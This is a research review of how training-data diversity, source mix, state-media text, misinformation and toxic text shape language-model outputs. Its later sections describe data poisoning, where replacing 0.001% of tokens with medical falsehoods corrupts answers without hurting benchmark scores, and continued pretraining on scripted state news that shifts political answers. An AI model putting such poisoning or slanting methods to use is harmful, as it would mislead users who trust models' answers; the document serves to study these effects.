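The experiment shows that changing the data changed the loss, but not that diversity was the reason. Every comparison used the same three datasets, so testing more models doesn't add levels of diversity. Web text covers both technology and medicine, so a mixture of patents and medical abstracts probably resembles it more than either does alone, and that resemblance could explain the change in loss. The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a straight line fitted to three random points explains half of the variation on average.

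Lower loss on web text also doesn't guarantee better answers to questions. And some of the larger models had hardly any training. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 6.36 million tokens, about one for every 1,100 parameters, which is far too few for it to learn much.

### The same number of words from more families

In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) came closer to varying only the diversity of sources. They used transcripts of what young children say and hear at home. Each training set had 100,000 words, taken from the transcripts of 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. The models were tiny, with 17.2 million parameters.

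Models trained on more children's transcripts were better at predicting new text from the whole group. The loss fell by about 0.124 bits per word for each unit increase in $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of children, so going from one child to 18 lowered it by about 0.36 bits per word. There was no clear trend (p = 0.28) on Zorro, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

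The gain in prediction seems to come from training text that better matches the test text. The similarity of their word frequencies explained more of the variation than the number of children did. In a related experiment, models trained on one child's transcripts predicted new text from the same home 0.77 bits per word better than text from other homes. If the test had covered a single family, 100,000 words from that family would probably have been better training data than a mixture from 18 families.

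Vocabulary gaps matter a lot when a model has seen only 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, but much less when it has seen trillions. Developers therefore can't learn much about web corpora from the size of this effect.

### Chest X-rays

Sourget and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect a collapsed lung, using five selections from a public collection of chest X-rays. They then compared diversity scores with the classifiers' performance. The table shows one version of the Vendi score, based on the directions of edges in the images. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

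| Training images | Number | Vendi score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 28.5 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 27.5 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 21.9 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 23.5 | 0.652 |
| ImagingDynamics scanner | 43,413 | 23.3 | 0.546 |

The images of men were the least diverse by this score but produced the best classifier. None of the image or metadata scores that use only the training set had a rank correlation above 0.4 with AUC. A score that compares the training images with the test images correlated more strongly, so similarity between the training and test data again seems to matter.

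With only five selections, though, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant. The selections also differ in more than diversity. The full set is twice as large as the others, and the ImagingDynamics images include only 36 positive cases, compared with 270 from the Philips scanner. Sourget and colleagues found signs that classifiers trained on images from both scanners had learned to use the scanner type as a shortcut for diagnosis.

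These correlations are weak evidence about language models, which learn to predict all kinds of text rather than one medical label. The warning about shortcuts probably applies better to them. For example, if nearly all the text from a new source takes one side of a dispute, a model could learn to associate that source's style with that side.

### Choosing the mix of topics and formats

Developers can also adjust the mix of a corpus without calculating a diversity score. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. The researchers used it to find a good mix in four steps.

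1. Small classifiers labeled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens.
2. The team trained 512 models with 50 million parameters on different mixes of topics, and did the same for formats.
3. From the results, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss on MMLU's exam questions and on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss.
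4. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens chosen according to that mix, and tested them on nine benchmarks.

| Starting data | Average score | With the chosen mix |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| DCLM classifier | 55.1% | 56.1% |

The chosen mix helped in all three cases, but it was not designed to be diverse. The best mix for MMLU contained a lot of science and technology, while the best one for HellaSwag had more pages on homes and hobbies and many more tutorials. Neither mix had equal shares of all 24 topics.

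The last two rows show one way to balance quality against variety. Wettig and colleagues first decided how much text to take from each category, then used the quality classifier to choose the best documents within it. This keeps the classifier from filling the corpus with the topics it tends to score highly. Using FineWeb-Edu alone lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%, but combining it with the chosen category mix raised the score to 62.5%.

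The team also sampled documents at random while matching the mix of topics and formats that each classifier had selected. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. Much of FineWeb-Edu's gain therefore comes from the topics and formats it selects.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tests whether repeating good text can make up for a lack of variety. The researchers trained German language models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Some training runs used broad web text, others used repeated passes over a smaller set of educational pages, and some began with the broad text and ended with the educational pages. The title suggests that repetition worked better. The comparison is useful for a developer choosing between these two datasets, but they differ in both quality and variety. Isolating the effect of diversity would require a broad set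 and a narrow set with the same educational scores.

### Forecasting from small training runs

WebOrganizer's method assumes that a data mix that works well for a small model will also work well for a larger one. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide* with 25 corpora, including versions of Dolma, C4 and FineWeb with different filters and mixes. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points and 100 tokens per parameter.

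The study's main measure, decision accuracy, is the share of corpus pairs for which the same corpus produces the better model at both the small size and 1 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80% on the average of ten benchmarks, or roughly 240 of the 300 possible pairs. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the computing needed for the larger one. Fitting curves through the results at several sizes takes more computing and was no more accurate.

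Some benchmarks are much easier to forecast than others. Very small models could rank the corpora on ARC-Easy's science questions, while forecasts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, hardly beat guessing. Scoring a small model by the probability it gives to the correct answer often helps, because that probability can rise before the model starts getting the question right. With these scores, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

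Random variation limits any forecast of model performance. For some corpora, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the largest model was as high as 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) formalizes how this affects rankings, which are more likely to change between model sizes when scores are noisy or close together. For the same reason, a one-point gain on a single benchmark in the WebOrganizer experiments is weak evidence.

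Later methods make these forecasts with less computing. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) uses models with fewer than 100 million parameters to rank datasets for a model with 1.2 billion. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model an expert's written solution and measures how well the model predicts each token. This method ranked the 25 DataDecide corpora as well as ordinary benchmark tests of small models did, with about one ten-thousandth of the computing.

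The training settings can still upset the ranking. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM won at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights), and the other version won at a slightly higher one. To explain this, they approximate the change in test loss after one training step as

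$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H g_{\text{train}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that text, and $H$ describes how the test loss curves. When $\eta$ is tiny, almost all of the change comes from the first term, which is largest when the training text pushes the weights in the direction that also helps on the test text. At higher rates, the curvature can reverse the order of two corpora.

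Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate. Across 23 versions of training data, this raised the correlation between the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model and a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model to more than 0.95. They ranked the data by loss on The Pile, so the rankings measure how well each corpus prepares a model for text like The Pile.

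None of these methods requires a theory of what makes data good. Everything in a corpus affects a small model trained on it, including the topics, errors and repetition. The developer only has to assume that the corpus will affect the larger model in a similar way. But the forecast doesn't show which property made the winning corpus better, so a win is no evidence that the corpus was more diverse or more accurate. The forecast also applies only to the chosen benchmarks and is of little use for models far larger than 1 billion parameters.

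The DataDecide corpora and models are public, so researchers could calculate several diversity scores for all 25 corpora and see whether any score predicts the models' benchmark ranking. The corpora also differ in their filters, so a correlation wouldn't prove that diversity caused the differences in performance. But the test would cover 25 datasets instead of the three in the Task2Vec experiment.

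### Similar answers to open questions

The text experiments varied the topics, formats, sources and quality of their training data, and most measured success by prediction loss or by questions with one right answer. None varied the range of opinions while keeping the subjects the same. A more natural way to test the effects of viewpoint diversity is to measure how varied a model's answers are to questions with many good answers.

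Language models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 such questions 50 times each and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

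These figures are far above the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers, but those pairs mostly answer different questions, and Jiang and colleagues call this only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that express different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity of these answers was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in one of the original tests. The repetition is therefore real, but smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

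Counting ideas shows more clearly how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. But people have been comparing time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has a good sample of human answers to the same questions, so it isn't clear whether the models are less varied than the people whose writing they learned from.

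Embedding scores can also exaggerate an improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank, a measure similar to the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120 across the pooled answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. The new answers were also harder to classify, so the count of ideas is rough.

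Some of the sameness appears before post-training. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave models the first few tokens of passages from their own training data and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They found 339 effectively distinct continuations in OLMo's training data and 297 in its output, a drop of 12%, using a version of the Vendi score that allows for differences between the openings. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, two older open models, the drop was about 8%. The gap was much larger when the models always chose the most likely next token. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the test measures variety of phrasing more than variety of ideas.

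Post-training appears to narrow the range further. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of models, one without post-training and one trained to follow instructions, on continuing Reddit conversations. In every pair, the replies from the model without post-training varied more in wording and meaning. A developer could therefore make a pretraining corpus more diverse and see little of that variety in the finished chatbot.

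Researchers could test whether viewpoint diversity in training data affects the variety of a model's answers by building two corpora that cover the same disputes in documents of similar length and quality. One might give 90% of the text on each dispute to a single position, and the other might divide it evenly among several. They could then train a model on each corpus, ask both models open questions about those disputes before and after identical post-training, and count the distinct positions and arguments in the answers.

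## Does changing the viewpoints or facts in training data change what a model says?

An intervention study can show that training text caused a model's answers, which comparing a corpus with a finished model can't do. In most intervention studies of viewpoints, the model's answers move toward the viewpoint of the added text, sometimes after surprisingly little of it. The size of this shift is much harder to predict than its direction, and post-training can weaken or even reverse the shift.

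Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers continue training an existing model on a new collection of text. This is a good way to test whether text can change a model's answers, but it is less reliable for predicting what would happen if a developer included the same text in the training data from the start.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, continued the training of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of about the same size. There was one collection each of news from left, center and right outlets, and one each of posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit communities. The team then tested the models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which gives social and economic scores from −10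 to 10.

The models generally moved toward the politics of the new text. RoBERTa moved furthest after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower scores are more liberal. But most shifts were small. On average, training on Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.61, while training on news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Longer training on more text didn't push the scores close to either extreme.

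The new text also affected how the models judged facts. Feng and colleagues taught versions of RoBERTa to recognize false political claims. Versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter about false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more from left-leaning ones. Versions trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. Their overall accuracy was between 86.0% and 88.6%, close to the original model's 88.8%, so comparing only overall accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

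Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They chose 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Other researchers had found that Grokipedia is politically to the right of Wikipedia. The team trained one copy of each model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions.

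They then measured how readily each model accepted a user's arguments in a five-turn debate. Other language models played the users and argued from left-wing or right-wing values. Each type of user defended both sides of every question. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach. The tested models therefore couldn't favor left-wing users just by agreeing with left-wing positions.

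The table shows how many percentage points more often each model accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Neither figure in the last column differs significantly from zero. Choosing Grokipedia over Wikipedia therefore changed the gap by about 14 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger one.

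This is strong evidence that political training text can change how a model treats people with different politics. It is less clear which feature of the text caused the change. Elbouanani and colleagues didn't measure the stances in the articles, and the two encyclopedias also differ in style and authorship. Training on Wikipedia narrowed the gap as well, so part of the change may come from further training on any encyclopedia. The results also don't show that Grokipedia is balanced, because right-leaning text could have offset a left lean that the models already had.

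### Chinese state media in training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is the most detailed research on how one kind of source affects models. Only one of its six studies changes training data. The others search for state media text in training data or look for signs of its influence in commercial models.

The researchers focused on what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese government scripted or selected. They had about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

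In the first study, the team searched for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl data. Software compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and counted the pair as a match if enough sequences overlapped. The team set the threshold after asking people how much overlap made them suspect copying. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

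Waight and colleagues point out that this is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison includes copies of state text from anywhere on the web but, for Wikipedia, only pages from its own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated text as for Wikipedia's.

Officials and journalists reuse many standard phrases, so a match doesn't prove that the government wrote the page. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who dropped all of those sites would still have about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matching documents.

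Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what the models had memorized. The team found 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

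The models might have done this without seeing the text if the phrases were easy to guess. To check, the researchers looked at how the openings continued in a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Openings from the state-coordinated text had more varied endings than the others, so they should have been harder to guess. The models had therefore probably been trained on this text or copies of it. The test doesn't show how much of it they saw or whether it affected their answers.

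### Extra training on scripted news

In the third study, the intervention, Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese text.

1. They made three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news; unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics, dates and lengths; and ordinary web pages from CulturaX without state-coordinated text.
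2. They continued the model's pretraining on each set separately and saved a copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000.
3. They gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.
4. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favorable to China.

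After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so they totaled at most about 3.3 million tokens. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web pages also made the answers more favorable, but by less.

Changing the training data could change the answers a great deal. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news also answered no and described China as a democratic country.

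Training in Chinese also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones.

Only the added text varied, so the experiment shows that training on scripted news can make a model more favorable to the Chinese government. The comparison with unscripted news also suggests that how an article presents its topic matters, although the articles were matched using broad topic groups. Results were similar with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

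The 80% figure is the share of questions on which the new answer was more favorable. It doesn't measure the size of the change, so slight shifts in tone on most questions could produce the same figure as complete reversals. The team also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and it rated more answers as reflecting positively on China after training on scripted news.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how much scripted news would matter in an ordinary corpus. The extra pretraining used only scripted news and came last, and later text tends to have more influence. The model's earlier training included little Chinese text to counteract the scripted news. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, by contrast, more than 98% of documents don't match state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how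 closely it resembles commercial training.

### Comparing answers in different languages

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

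The researchers then had language models judge answers from four commercial models to a similar set of questions. The answer to the Chinese question was more favorable to China in 69% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

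The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Models tended to be more favorable to a country's government in its own language than in English if the country had little press freedom. For countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favorable. The pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, so the cause isn't just that models are more positive in some languages.

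These audits tested finished models, so they can't show what caused the differences. Chinese speakers with no ties to the government may also write more favorably about China than English speakers do, and developers might use different post-training data in different languages. The 37-country result is a correlation, and only ten of the countries are in the two lowest categories of press freedom. Those ten may also differ from the rest in how much text they put online and how well models handle their languages.

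Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems reasonable for the direction of the effect, since the intervention shows that text from state-coordinated media can change a model's answers, and the first two studies show that this text is in open training data and probably in commercial data too. The studies don't show how much of the 75.3% comes from that text. The audits also used models from 2023 and 2024, although Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the tests with newer models for a companion website.

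### A small amount of false text

False statements can affect a model even when they make up a tiny share of its training corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced part of a corpus with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing only 0.001% of the tokens made the models more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well on common medical benchmarks as models trained on the original corpus.

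An audit of the whole corpus would be very unlikely to detect such a small change. If the change raised the share of false claims from 2% to 2.001%, people would have to check about 750 million randomly chosen claims to get the margin of error down to the size of the increase.

The result doesn't mean that every corpus with a 2% error share produces a dangerous model, because the study concentrated its misinformation on particular medical topics. Ordinary errors are spread over many subjects, and correct text often contradicts them. If a corpus of 100 billion tokens had a million tokens of accurate text about one medicine, replacing a million unrelated tokens with false text about that medicine would change only 0.001% of the corpus but make half of its text on the medicine false.

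Measuring accuracy by topic, as in the earlier counts of documents that support specific medical myths, is therefore more useful than measuring it across the whole corpus.

### When unwanted text helps

Developers often remove offensive text from training data, hoping the model will produce less of it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make the model harder to correct later. Unlike most of the other researchers, Li, Chen and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Each model had 1 billion parameters and learned from the same set of about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added text from the forum 4chan in steps, up to 25% of the training data.

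Before any correction, models trained with more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. The team then tried several ways to reduce the toxicity, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity as it writes. The table shows average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one set of test prompts.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
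|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic before correction and less toxic after every kind of correction. The difference after correction was small with supervised fine-tuning but large with DPO and steering. Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. Simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from the models' internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

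Steering worked best at about 10%, and DPO did slightly better at 15% on this test but worse at 20%. The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering had much less of this side effect.

The ideal share of 4chan text could be very different for a larger model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. The models trained with 4chan text also had more training text overall, because the 4chan text was added to a fixed amount of C4. Still, the results fit an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

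The 4chan posts came from the forum's politics board, so the experiment changed the range of political opinions in the training data as well as the amount of abuse. Li and colleagues didn't test the models' political answers. A developer who removes such a source because it is toxic may also change the range of viewpoints in the corpus, and would have to measure the two effects separately.

### How post-training changes the result

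Post-training can reverse how two models rank, as DPO did in the toxicity experiment. It can also weaken the effect of pretraining. When Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese, the extra pretraining had less effect on the model's answers about China, whichever set of documents they had used for it.

In other cases, a preference becomes visible only after post-training. Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for China in the earlier tests of international conflicts until its developer post-trained it. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favorable to China on 99% of the prompts, in both languages. The two models differ in both pretraining data and post-training, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

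Post-training may also mask political differences without removing them. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Tam used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave both versions 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences about politics, history or science.

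Before post-training, the model often wrote like an advocate, describing abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster. After post-training, it gave neutral descriptions or listed arguments on both sides. Its internal activity also varied less along the partisan direction, with the range of scores falling from 1.75 to 0.40. But the direction was still there. In earlier experiments, researchers had made the post-trained model write more partisan text by pushing its activity along this direction, although the text sometimes leaned the opposite way from what they intended.

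Tam concludes that the model's neutrality is fragile. The experiments partly support this, because someone who can alter a model's internal activity can bring back partisan text. But a model has to distinguish Republican from Democratic arguments to summarize both fairly, so keeping that distinction isn't evidence of a hidden preference. The study covers only one model. Tam found the partisan direction in the post-trained version and warns that the earlier version's scores can't be read as left or right.

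The way researchers ask a question also affects what a model says. Tam argues that models can seem left-leaning on tests that force them to agree or disagree, yet give balanced answers when they can write freely. If so, models with the same corpus and post-training could show a clear lean on one test and none on another.

### Can measurements of a corpus forecast answers?

Researchers can often predict which way a change in training data will shift a model's stance, but not how far. If a developer adds a lot of clearly slanted text at the end of training, the model will probably move toward that slant. But the same encyclopedia articles affected one Qwen3 model much more than the other, so results from one model size don't reliably apply to another.

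The average correlation of 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found between the stances of corpora and models doesn't solve this problem. Even taken at face value, a correlation of $r$ leaves a typical forecasting error of

$$\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sqrt{1-0.88^2} \approx 0.47$$

times the error from ignoring the corpus and always predicting the average. Knowing the corpus would therefore cut the error by about half. The figure also compares different issues, so it can't show how far a model would move if a developer changed the share of text on one side from 60% to 50%.

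To forecast that, researchers would need to train several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in this share and fit a curve to the models' answers. No study described here did this. Researchers can use small training runs to predict which corpus will produce the higher-scoring model on many benchmarks. This might also work for stances, but they would need to test that separately.

The overall share of false claims in training data is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy. The medical study shows that a change far too small for an audit to detect can affect answers on particular topics. Counting the true and false documents about one claim should be more informative, and a developer who finds mostly false text about a medicine has good reason to expect errors about that medicine. But no tested formula converts that count into an error rate. Models trained on two corpora with the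 same count could also give different answers if the correct text in one corpus is clearer or repeated more often.

How well the mix of sources predicts a model's output depends on whether the developer wants to forecast its output before or after correction. Without correction, models trained on a larger share of 4chan text produced more toxic output, at least up to a 20% share. After DPO or steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, so a forecast based on the uncorrected models would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

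The share of training text that comes from state-coordinated media suggests which way a model's political answers will lean, especially in a language with few other sources. A list of websites would give a bad estimate of that share, because most of the text in CulturaX that matched state-coordinated media was on sites that weren't known government or news outlets. A developer would have to search the documents for copied passages, then test the finished model in each language its users speak.
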